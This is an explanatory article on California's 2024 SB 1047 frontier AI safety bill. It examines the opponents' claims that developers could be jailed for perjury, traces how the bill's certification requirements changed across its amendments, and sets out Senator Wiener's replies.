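# Claims that California's SB 1047 would send AI developers to prison for perjury

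## What was SB 1047, and how was it to be enforced?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Until that August, the bill would have required companies training such models to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Startups opposed to the bill wrote that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The senator behind the bill called this claim "categorically false". Both remarks appear in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

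State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, carried SB 1047. Its sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that managed $42 billion, campaigned against the bill. So did Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that Garry Tan runs. More than 140 technology companies signed Y Combinator's open letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Prominent AI researchers were divided over the bill. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the supporters, and Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the critics.

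### From introduction to veto

Legislators amended the bill ten times in under seven months, so people arguing about it can easily quote different versions without noticing. LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, lists the dates and votes in its action history.

| Date (2024) | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 20 March to 16 May | Five rounds of amendment in the Senate |
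| 21 May | The Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| 20 June | Assembly amendments abolish an exemption for models that a developer had judged harmless before training, and add outside audits from 2028 |
| 3 July | Further amendments rewrite the enforcement section and widen the protection of whistleblowers |
| 15 August | The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill with amendments that take out the perjury provision; they enter the text on 19 August |
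| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill |

The version of 3 July is the best guide to the dispute because it was the current text when the argument over prison was at its height and the last version with a certification under penalty of perjury. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reproduces it.

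### Covered models and their developers

Under the July text, a newly trained model was a "covered model" if it met two tests. Its training had to use more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations by which the industry measures the size of a training run, and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of that many operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the committee's 18 June hearing. On that estimate, no existing product met the definition. Goldman gave GPT-5, which OpenAI was still building, as the kind of model that would.

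A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The result counted as a new covered model, and the company became responsible for it. No separate cost test applied to the fine-tuning. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million. That is still far more than most startups could spend, but it means a company could in principle be covered without itself spending the $100 million that the bill's defenders usually quoted.

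From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed both operation counts in the thresholds by regulation. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, complained to Goldman that officials "could move the threshold up or down". He was right about the operation counts, but the Division could not have changed the $100 million figure. That figure would have risen with inflation, and any other change would have required a new act of the legislature.

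Startups had more reason to worry about the bill's early versions. When Wiener introduced it, his office promised in the press release *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development* that its duties would not reach "startups developing less potent models". But the text of 20 March, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed, had no cost test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. As training grows cheaper, a small company might well build such a model for a modest sum. The cost test was in the text by 5 June.

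The word "developer" also caused confusion, because in ordinary speech a software developer is a person who writes code. The bill used it to mean the "person" that carried out the initial training of a covered model, or the heavy fine-tuning just described, and "person" included corporations, partnerships and other organisations as well as individuals. An engineer employed by an AI company was not the developer, and neither was a startup that built an application on someone else's model. In practice the developers would have been a handful of very large companies, though Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, pointed out to Goldman that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers train large models too.

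A developer's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that anyone had fine-tuned below the threshold. The Assembly committee, which favoured the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of all of these. Its analysis cited a leaked specification that put GPT-4's original training at roughly 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and OpenAI guidance suggesting that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000. An outsider could therefore alter a model substantially with a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to make them responsible for it. The committee's remedy was to let the Division revise the thresholds later, which left the problem unsolved for the first years.

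### Critical harms and the safety and security protocol

All of these duties concerned one class of outcome, which the bill called "critical harm". The July text listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions;
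- losses on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had done it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere, or harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to it. A chatbot that helped a swindler or produced a fake pornographic image fell far short of the bill's threshold, and Wiener told Goldman that other bills before the legislature dealt with such problems. The fourth item is the loosest, and critics who called the bill vague could fairly point to it.

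The definition did, however, cover harms that a model "enabled" as well as those it caused, so it included misuse by other people. The startups were right in their letter that developers would have had to consider misuse in advance. Whether anyone could have gone to jail for doing so poorly depends on how the state would have enforced the duty.

The bill's main instrument was the safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing a covered model and managing its risks. Before training began, a developer had to adopt a protocol, put cybersecurity protections in place, and be able to shut the model down promptly. The protocol had to set out specific tests, the results that would be good enough, how the tests allowed for later modification of the model, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. It also had to be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the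 tests and check whether the developer had followed the protocol. Senior staff had to take responsibility for carrying it out. The developer had to review the protocol every year, give the Frontier Model Division a copy, and send any revised version within ten business days.

The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's only definition of that phrase was that it did not mean full certainty or practical certainty.

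Before using or releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, and put reasonable safeguards in place. It could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm. After release, it had to report safety incidents to the Division within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to send the Division an annual certification, made "under penalty of perjury", that it had complied with these requirements.

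### Civil suits and penalties

Under the July text, a developer that failed in any of these duties committed an "unlawful act" and could face a civil lawsuit. The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, could sue to enforce any part of the bill. The Labor Commissioner, who handles complaints about employers, could sue over breaches of the whistleblower section that also violated the state's Labor Code. The Frontier Model Division could advise the Attorney General on possible violations but could not sue.

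The main penalty was a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, valued at average cloud prices. A court could impose up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for any later one. For a model that only just met the $100 million test, the maximum was about $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. The penalties applied only to violations from 1 January 2026. Courts could also award monetary damages, punitive damages and legal fees. They could order a developer to modify a model, shut it down or delete it, but only if the model had already caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

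The whistleblower section barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Existing law mainly protects people who report legal violations, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). SB 1047 also covered employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

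Wiener's side tended to describe this scheme as narrower than it was. In his public letter to a16z and Y Combinator, which Goldman quoted, Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer failed to evaluate a model or take steps against catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The July text required actual harm or an imminent threat before a court could order a shutdown or deletion, but not before it could impose the percentage penalties. The Attorney General could therefore have sought a fine from a company that never wrote a protocol, even if no harm had occurred. The August amendments brought the bill closer to Wiener's description. According to Tech Policy Press, they reduced the Attorney General's ability to seek civil penalties before any harm occurred.

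Ari Kagan, an AI consultant who worked with Wiener, had earlier called the scheme "extremely light-touch enforcement" at a town hall covered in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. He reasoned that the Attorney General's office had little capacity and would pursue only extraordinarily important cases. That prediction is plausible, but nothing in the bill required the office to limit itself to such cases.

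Wiener made a better point about existing law when he told Lawfare (2024) that developers "can be sued today" and that their existing exposure was far broader than anything the bill would add. California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis listed that rule as background. But the bill left such claims untouched, so its penalties would have been in addition to them.

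### The one criminal provision

The enforcement section provided for civil penalties, damages and court orders, but not prison sentences. Even a company that ignored the protocol requirement altogether, or released a model it had every reason to think dangerous, would have faced only those remedies under SB 1047 itself.

The certification was the exception. According to the digest, the official summary that accompanies California bills, the certification in the July text would expand "the scope of the crime of perjury". The digest includes this for a budgetary reason. California must normally reimburse local governments for state-imposed duties, but not when the cost arises from a new crime or a change to an existing one, and the last section of the bill relied on that exemption. The drafters therefore had to look for any crime that the bill created or widened, and perjury was the only one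 they recorded.

A person could face prison only over that signed document. The Attorney General could sue a developer for skipping its tests, and an officer who certified that the company had run them, knowing it had not, could be prosecuted.

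## Who said developers would go to jail, and what exactly did they say?

Opponents of SB 1047 made three different claims about prison, and some of them made more than one in the same document:

- a developer that lied to the state about its model could face jail for perjury;
- the bill's standards were so vague that even a developer who tried honestly to meet them could face a perjury charge;
- a developer could go to jail because of what other people did with its model.

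The bill's text supports the claim about lying, and the claim about vague standards raises a real legal question. The claim about other people's misuse, which more than 140 startups signed, is by far the weakest, because the bill's only criminal provision covered developers' own sworn statements.

### Warnings from April to mid-June 2024

In early April, when the bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, listed "potentially criminal liability" among the bill's "excessively harsh penalties" in an article about its letter to legislators. At that stage, a developer had to swear to a positive safety determination, meaning that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities in a model it had not yet trained. CalChamber objected to this certification, calling the certainty it required "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". "Certainty"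 overstated the test, which was what a developer could reasonably exclude, but it was fair to worry about swearing to the safety of an untrained model.

CalChamber also complained that developers could be liable for failing to foresee harmful uses of their models by others, but it did not connect this complaint with prison.

Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, was blunter about the same early version of the bill. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony".

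After the Senate passed the bill on 21 May, a writer for another newsletter, From the New World, told readers that it would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". In the writer's account, a developer could either claim what the bill by then called a limited duty exemption, at the risk of "felony perjury", or go without it and face months or years of compliance work. But the perjury risk in this account came from the sworn claim to the exemption, and a failed prediction would not by itself have made that claim a lie. The writer also quoted the Senate Appropriations Committee as expecting counties to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on "increased incarceration costs". Any bill that widened the crime of perjury could lead to a similar estimate, so the figure does not show that the committee expected prison for developers who guessed wrong.

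Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, made a more careful case for honest developers to Bloomberg Law in early June. He accepted that a perjury penalty "makes a lot of sense if you're assessing retrospective statements", but a certification made before training was a forecast. Lengerich asked how he could prove that his view of a general-purpose technology's future risks would match that of an unknown judge and jury ten years from now, with no case law to go on. Andrew Ng made a related complaint in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, warning that perjury could bring "fines and even jail time".

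By mid-June, some opponents had stopped mentioning the certification when they mentioned criminal liability. ALEC Action (2024), a lobbying group, joined representatives of eight organisations in a letter to the legislature on 14 June, and summarised the bill as "potentially holding developers criminally and civilly liable". International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which dates from the same month and may be the same letter, states more specifically that the limited duty exemption would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", which could expose them to "criminal and civil liability for actions beyond their control". That sentence does not mention that criminal liability depended on a false sworn statement, or that developers could choose not to claim the exemption.

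### The a16z interview and campaign site

On 19 June, a16z published an interview with Anjney Midha, one of its general partners, edited from an episode of its podcast. The firm made two of the three claims on that page, which was addressed to startup founders and engineers.

The introduction to *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) says that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the Frontier Model Division "could land a developer in jail for perjury". This was close to correct, leaving out only that the developer would have to know the statement was false.

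The interview itself, unlike the introduction, treats prison as a consequence of what customers do. The interviewer told Midha that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers", who would need to prove that nobody could use their models for attacks. Midha called it misguided to impose "civil and criminal liability on model developers when downstream users do something bad". He compared this to holding a carmaker liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car, and said that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI. Midha never mentioned perjury in the published interview, and a reader could not tell that the jail time he feared and the jail time in the introduction had to come from the same signed document.

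Midha ended by asking listeners to read the bill, call their Assembly members and post their views online. The firm also launched a campaign site, stopsb1047.com. According to Transformer, the site included a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives and a claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development".

### The Y Combinator letter

Y Combinator's open letter to lawmakers appeared within days of the a16z interview. ITPro reported that its signatories worked in fields including healthcare and finance. The signatories mentioned jail while arguing that responsibility for misuse should lie "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (Silicon Republic, 24 June 2024) quotes the passage on jail in full.

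The signatories argued that developers often cannot predict every use of their models, and that liability for unintended misuse would discourage investment. They added that a penalty of perjury would mean developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They called this "a standard of product liability no other product in the world suffers from".

Product liability is the wrong comparison because it concerns the harm a defective product does, while perjury concerns a false statement by the person who signs it. The two could overlap only if a developer swore that its model was safe enough, a criminal then misused the model, and the misuse suggested that the sworn statement was false. Even then, it would not be perjury unless the person who signed the statement knew it was false at the time. The signatories left that condition out, and the word "simply"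 makes the omission worse by implying that failing to foresee the misuse would be enough.

A company may have signed the letter without believing this sentence. The letter covered several subjects, including the computing threshold, the shutdown requirement and the risk that companies would leave California. ITPro's summary of the letter's four main concerns did not mention jail.

At least one critic went further than Y Combinator. The most extreme statement, which Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes without naming its author, described the Frontier Model Division as having "police powers" to "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". By this account, developers could be jailed even if they had not lied and no customer had misused their model. The bill did not make research a crime, and the Division could not arrest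 anyone or bring a civil suit.

### Wiener's letter of 1 July

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He addressed the jail claim first, calling it a "scare tactic" meant to convince founders that they would go to jail if something went wrong with a model they built.

His main argument was that perjury means "knowingly making a false statement under oath". He pointed out that people already face the penalty for perjury when they apply for a driver's licence or file a tax return. He then said that good-faith mistakes, harms that result from a model, and incorrect predictions about how a model will perform are not perjury. This directly answered Y Combinator, because a developer that failed to foresee a misuse had made an incorrect prediction, and the misuse itself was a harm resulting from the model.

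Wiener treated a16z differently. He called the interviewer's phrase about "civil and in some cases criminal liability" misleading because it suggested that the bill covered startups and did not explain that criminal liability was "limited to people who intentionally lie to the government". The introduction to a16z's own page was close to his position on the second point. He also wrote of "criminal exposure that simply does not exist in the bill". That is wrong as a description of the whole bill, since he acknowledged in the next paragraph that liars could face prosecution. In context, he seems to have meant that honest developers had no such exposure.

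The rest of the letter dealt with other objections:

- On civil liability, he relied on existing law, as he did in his remarks to Lawfare.
- On the fear that companies would leave, he replied that moving would not help them, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California.
- On open-source models, he wrote that the shutdown requirement did not apply once a model had left the developer's possession.
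- On vagueness, he invited critics to suggest clearer wording, and complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal.

Wiener's answer on vagueness was his least satisfactory response to the argument about prison. Y Combinator had complained that judges could interpret the bill's terms however they liked. Wiener defended the drafting in general but did not discuss what loose terms would mean for an officer who had to sign a statement about them under penalty of perjury. His comparison with tax returns does not help much either, because a tax return mostly records what has already happened, and Lengerich objected to swearing to the future.

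### a16z's reply of 2 August

a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied a month later in the letter *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He denied that the firm was fearmongering and devoted one of the letter's seven sections to perjury.

Ramaswamy began by defending the phrase that Wiener had called misleading, though he changed its wording. He quoted it as a claim that the bill would impose civil and sometimes criminal liability on "startups and their founders", but the interviewer in June had said "model developers". More importantly, Ramaswamy did not defend Midha's next claim, that developers would be criminally liable when downstream users did something bad. He based the firm's case on the certification instead.

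Ramaswamy quoted the bill's text at the time, which required a developer to describe the "nature and magnitude of critical harms" that its model might reasonably cause or enable, and to assess the risk that following its safety and security protocol would not be enough to prevent them. He correctly argued that the bill imposed criminal liability in some cases, because the developer had to sign this under penalty of perjury. He added that, as far as a16z knew, no government had ever required software developers to certify the possible risks of their products in this way before putting them on the market.

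He then conceded that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". His one correction was that California's test is wilfulness, which he explained as being willing to commit the act and knowing the facts. This is hard to reconcile with Y Combinator's statement, because a developer who fails to anticipate a misuse does not know about it.

The remaining argument was about judgement. Officers would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and Ramaswamy wrote that they might face criminal liability if they left out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". "Regardless of likelihood" goes too far, because the text he had just quoted asked only about harms that a model might "reasonably" cause or enable. But he was right that there was a difficulty, since two competent people could disagree about how large a risk was, and one of them would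 have to sign. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, raised the same problem about prosecutors, warning in *California’s Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* that officials might end up "arbitrarily deciding whether an organization's mistakes are honest".

Ramaswamy's most practical objection was that, even if no one was convicted, lawyers would tell their clients to list every risk they could think of, making the certifications longer and less informative. He cited research by Joost Impink and colleagues on financial disclosure, which found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. He also expected the cost to fall hardest on startups, which would have to hire outside lawyers while large companies used their own. These are serious reasons to object to a perjury penalty, even if Wiener was right about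 who could go to jail.

But they apply only to companies that would have had to sign, and the letter exaggerated how widely that requirement applied. Ramaswamy wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but only fine-tuning above the computing threshold made a startup a developer. Brookings attributed a16z's claims about fine-tuning to a misreading of the word "developer". Ramaswamy's better argument was that some AI startups, including several in a16z's portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Wiener's assurance that the bill did not apply to startups was therefore also too simple.

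### Trade groups after Wiener's denial

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, kept making the claim about misuse after Wiener disputed it. Its undated web page for the public, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, refers to his objections that the bill did not threaten prison as "complaints". The group argued that the certification covered harm caused by any user of any app built on a model, so developers would have to imagine every conceivable bad outcome. It called this an "impossible task" and wrote that failing at it "could result in being charged with perjury". It also repeated Ball's comparison to prosecuting Ford because someone used a Mustang in a bank robbery.

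To rebut Wiener, they pointed out that the bill required a certification under penalty of perjury, and that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. Both statements were correct at the time, but they show only that a developer could have gone to prison for lying, which Wiener had not denied.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) made the narrower claim. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), sent on 6 August to Assembly Appropriations Committee chair Buffy Wicks, NVCA president Bobby Franklin listed "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities" among the bill's penalties. This matches the introduction to the a16z interview almost word for word. But Franklin presented imprisonment as a penalty for failing to make the required certifications. A company that failed to certify might have faced a civil suit, but it could not have committed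 perjury because it would not have made a sworn statement.

### How the claims spread

The claims reached legislators through lobbying letters, and reached founders and voters through the a16z podcast, the campaign site and social media. The clearest measure of their reach is the number of companies that signed the Y Combinator letter. Transformer described the form letter on stopsb1047.com but did not report how many people had sent it.

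Silicon Republic printed Y Combinator's sentence about jail without examining whether the bill supported it, while Transformer printed it with Wiener's denial. Goldman, writing for *Fortune* in mid-July, reported that developers would have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury but did not repeat the jail claim. Daniel Jeffries, the startup chief executive, told her that he had read every version of the bill and that the perjury requirement had survived all the changes, which was true in July. By 13 August, Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) was listing "criminal penalties" among critics' objections, alongside the shutdown requirement.

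Opponents also reused one another's text. Franklin warned Wicks of "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation, harm California's economy", the exact words of the June coalition letter. Both letters mistakenly call the bill the Frontier Artificial Intelligence "Systems" Act instead of "Models". Franklin also quoted the same formula for fines that CalChamber had quoted in April, based on the cost of developing a model, but the July text used the cost of computing power. He objected to a "hazardous capability" test from the exemption that legislators had abolished on 20 June. The committee about to vote on the bill was reading a warning about prison that described a certification from an earlier version, less than two weeks before the perjury provision left the bill.

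## What did the bill require developers to swear to?

Between February and July 2024, legislators changed which statements the bill's perjury wording applied to. At first it applied only to a developer's claim, made before training, that a model would lack dangerous capabilities. From mid-April to mid-June it also applied to certifications that the company had complied with the bill. By July it applied only to those certifications, and no company had to submit one until its model was in use. LegiScan lists twelve versions of the bill, and two people could describe the perjury provision quite differently while each quoting a genuine version.

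| Version (2024) | Content under penalty of perjury | Signatory | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Basis for a positive safety determination, if the developer made one | Developer; no officer named | Before training |
| 20 March and 8 April | The same | The same | The same |
| 16 April | Basis for a limited duty exemption, if the developer claimed one | Developer; no officer named | Before training |
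| 16 April | Compliance, with test methods and results, if tests after training showed that the model qualified for the exemption | Developer; no officer named | Within 30 days of release |
| 16 April | Compliance, with an account of the model's hazardous capabilities, if it had no exemption | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Every year |
| 5 June | The same three documents, with a reworded test for the exemption | As on 16 April | As on 16 April |
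| 3 July | Compliance | Developer; no officer named | Within 30 days of first release |
| 3 July | Compliance, with an account of possible critical harms, the protocol's weaknesses and the officer's checks | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Every year while the model is in use |

### The positive safety determination

The bill Wiener introduced already contained the perjury wording. That version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to consider before training a model whether they could make a positive safety determination. To make one, they had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, while allowing a margin for safety and accounting for later modifications.

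A hazardous capability was one that someone could use to cause harm on the scale described earlier, if that harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The capability counted even if it emerged only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The determination therefore came very close to a prediction, because the developer had to judge a model that did not yet exist, including what those experts might later make of it.

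No developer had to make that prediction, however. A developer had to consider the question, but it signed a certification only if it decided the answer was yes. The bill also described a fairly modest way to reach that answer. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another model that already had a determination. By 8 April, the bill also required that the model have no greater general capability than the one used for comparison. A company some way behind the leaders could have relied on such a comparison, but a company building the most capable model in the world would have had no suitable model to compare it with.

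The certification had to specify "the basis for that conclusion". Lengerich, the startup founder who objected to swearing to the future, described this in his notes on the bill as applying criminal law to the accuracy of the assessment. "If you get your future prediction wrong, you might go to jail," he wrote. But a developer's stated reasons can be true even if its conclusion turns out to be wrong. If a company swore that its model would be weaker than an existing one because it was using less data and computing power, and the model turned out not to be weaker, the statement about data and computing power would still be true. Lengerich had a stronger point when he asked whether anyone can "perjure a future prediction". The certification would have had to state the conclusion as well as its basis, and the bill did not separate what the developer knew from what it expected.

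### What followed without a determination

A developer that made no determination could still train its model, but it first had to meet the cybersecurity, shutdown and protocol duties described earlier and follow official guidance and industry best practice. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

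After training, the developer had to test the model. If the results were good enough, it could then make the positive safety determination and send the Frontier Model Division a certification with its methods and results. If not, it had to put safeguards in place before release and certify its compliance every year. Neither of these later certifications was under penalty of perjury in the February text or the California Legislature's text of 8 April.

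Until mid-April, a developer could avoid any risk of perjury under the bill by declining to make the determination before training. It would then have had to pay for the safety programme that the bill existed to require. Critics who said at this stage that developers had to swear their models were safe were treating an optional way to avoid that programme as a requirement.

The official digest may have added to the confusion. In both February and April, it described the annual certification and then immediately said that the bill expanded "the scope of the crime of perjury". It did not mention the certification made before training, which was the only one with perjury wording, so anyone who read only the digest would probably have connected perjury with the annual certification.

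### The clause on good-faith errors

The February text had no provision for a developer that honestly misjudged its model. The 20 March version had one, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. A developer that made a "good faith error" in its determination would count as having complied if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties that applied to models without a determination.

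The time limit made the clause narrow. Testing a newly trained model often shows that it is more capable than its developer expected, and the clause suited that case well. It did not protect a developer that discovered the problem six months after release. That developer would have had to argue that its determination was reasonable when made, because under the bill, relying on an unreasonable determination did not excuse a developer from its other duties.

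Under the bill, a determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. A risk was foreseeable only if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several official and standard-setting bodies, had identified it by the time of release. A developer would therefore not have been at fault for missing a misuse that nobody had thought of, which is nearly the reverse of what the Y Combinator letter later claimed. One flaw was that the rule did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company could in principle have acted unreasonably by overlooking a danger known only to a competitor.

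The 8 April text left it unclear whether a developer that had reported an honest error could still be accused of relying on an unreasonable determination. The 16 April amendments clarified that an error reported under the clause did not count as unreasonable.

All of this concerned whether a developer had complied with the bill, and the clause mattered mainly for civil penalties. It did not mention perjury or give immunity from prosecution. But a developer that had honestly misjudged its model had little need for immunity because, as Brookings pointed out, perjury in California requires a statement that the person knows to be false.

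### More certifications under penalty of perjury

The amendments of 16 April renamed the "positive safety determination" the "limited duty exemption". They also changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer no longer had to make the determination. The new name was more accurate, because a developer was applying to be excused from certain duties, which remained in force if it did not apply.

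The same amendments extended the perjury provision. In the 16 April text, the words "under penalty of perjury" also appear in the certification that followed testing and in the annual certification. Developers could no longer avoid the risk of perjury by forgoing the exemption, because those without one now had to sign every year. In May, From the New World still described a choice between "felony perjury" and a long compliance process, although by then that process also ended in a document signed under penalty of perjury.

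Critics could have made more of the change. In the annual certification, an officer had to swear that the company had complied with the whole section on developers' safety duties. One of those duties was to "implement all covered guidance", which included industry best practices such as the precautions and testing procedures of companies with comparable models. No official list of these practices existed, and competitors might not have disclosed theirs. An officer could check whether the company had a shutdown procedure, but could hardly be sure that it had followed every best practice in the industry. This requirement was a better example of vagueness than the prediction about safety, which a company could decline to make.

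On 5 June, legislators softened the test for the exemption. The text of that date on LegiPlex required a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, replacing the requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The bill now stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, which partly addressed CalChamber's complaint that it demanded an impossible degree of certainty. The amended bill kept the good-faith clause.

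The 5 June text also seems to have widened the certification requirement that applied after release. Under the April text, a developer had to send a certification only if its tests showed that the model was exempt. Under the June text, a developer had to send one after determining "if" an exemption applied, and had to explain "whether" it did. This wording suggests that every developer that had tested its model would have had to sign.

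### The end of the exemption

The exemption lasted only two more weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "eliminating the limited duty exemption" among its proposed amendments in its analysis for the 18 June hearing, and these entered the text on 20 June. From then on, no version of the bill required or allowed a developer to swear, before training, that its model would be safe. The amendments thus removed the main thing Lengerich had objected to in his comments to Bloomberg Law early that month.

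Removing the exemption also meant that a company could no longer skip the protocol on the grounds that its model was plainly weaker than others already on the market. Every developer of a covered model now had the full set of duties, and any that released its model would have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

The section on developers' duties in the 3 July text no longer had a good-faith clause. The earlier clause had applied only to errors about the exemption. It is not among the words that the 3 July amendments deleted, so it must have been removed on 20 June along with the exemption. The rule on foreseeable risks was also gone. The words "good faith" remained in the whistleblower section, where they described employees who report a concern.

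When Wiener assured founders on 1 July that good-faith mistakes were not perjury, he was therefore relying on California's general perjury law, not on his own bill. That law may have been enough. But an explicit sentence in the bill would have been easy to write and would have made it much harder for opponents to tell honest founders that they were at risk.

### The two certifications in the July text

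The 3 July version of the bill, available on LegiScan, required a developer to send the Division a certification of compliance within 30 days after first making a model available for commercial or public use. A developer that had already certified a model did not need to certify a modified copy of it. The bill did not require the certification to contain anything beyond the statement of compliance.

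The annual certification was much fuller. The Division would set its format and date, and the chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer" had to sign it. It had to contain at least:

- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives "may reasonably cause or enable", and the outcome of the developer's own assessment of this before release;
- an assessment of the risk that following the safety and security protocol might not be enough to prevent such harms;
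- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests performed, and contact details for any third parties the officer had relied on;
- from 2028, the latest report by the outside auditor.

The 5 June text did not include the third item and instead let the Division ask for any other useful information. The item added paperwork, but it also gave an honest officer some protection, because writing down which reports she had read and whose advice she had taken would leave a record of what she believed and why. An officer who had checked nothing would have had to say so or invent something.

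Until 3 July, the bill called for a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor. It then called instead for an audit report, which had to list any noncompliance the auditor found. An officer could therefore have had to swear that the company was in compliance while attaching a report listing ways it was not. The sensible course would have been to disclose the problem in the certification, though the bill did not specify how an officer should certify compliance when there were exceptions.

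A developer would have had to submit the annual certification only while its model was in commercial or public use, or available for such use. A company that trained a covered model but never used it commercially or released it would not have had to sign anything under penalty of perjury. On a plain reading, a company that published a model for anyone to download might have had to certify every year for as long as the model remained available.

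The Division would review the certifications each year and publish a summary of its findings. It could also charge a fee for each submission to cover its costs.

### Facts, judgements and forecasts

Wiener's comparison with tax returns fits some parts of the July certifications well. Many of the duties left little room for opinion, such as writing a protocol before training, sending the Division a copy, and reporting a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. The tests performed and the materials reviewed were also matters of fact. An officer who lied about any of these would have acted much like a taxpayer who invents a deduction.

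Other duties required judgement. The developer's cybersecurity had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", and its safeguards had to be "reasonable". Most importantly, it could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Because the officer had to certify compliance with the whole section, the certification implied that the company's model did not pose such a risk. In his letter for a16z, Ramaswamy concentrated on the list of possible harms, but the statement of compliance required judgements at least as difficult. The certification due after release consisted only of that statement, and the bill did not provide for any explanation there of how the company had reached its judgements.

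The July version of the bill required developers only to "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal standards agency) and other reputable bodies. This change removed the worst of the uncertainty about guidance, because an officer can truthfully swear to having considered a document without being sure of having satisfied every line of it.

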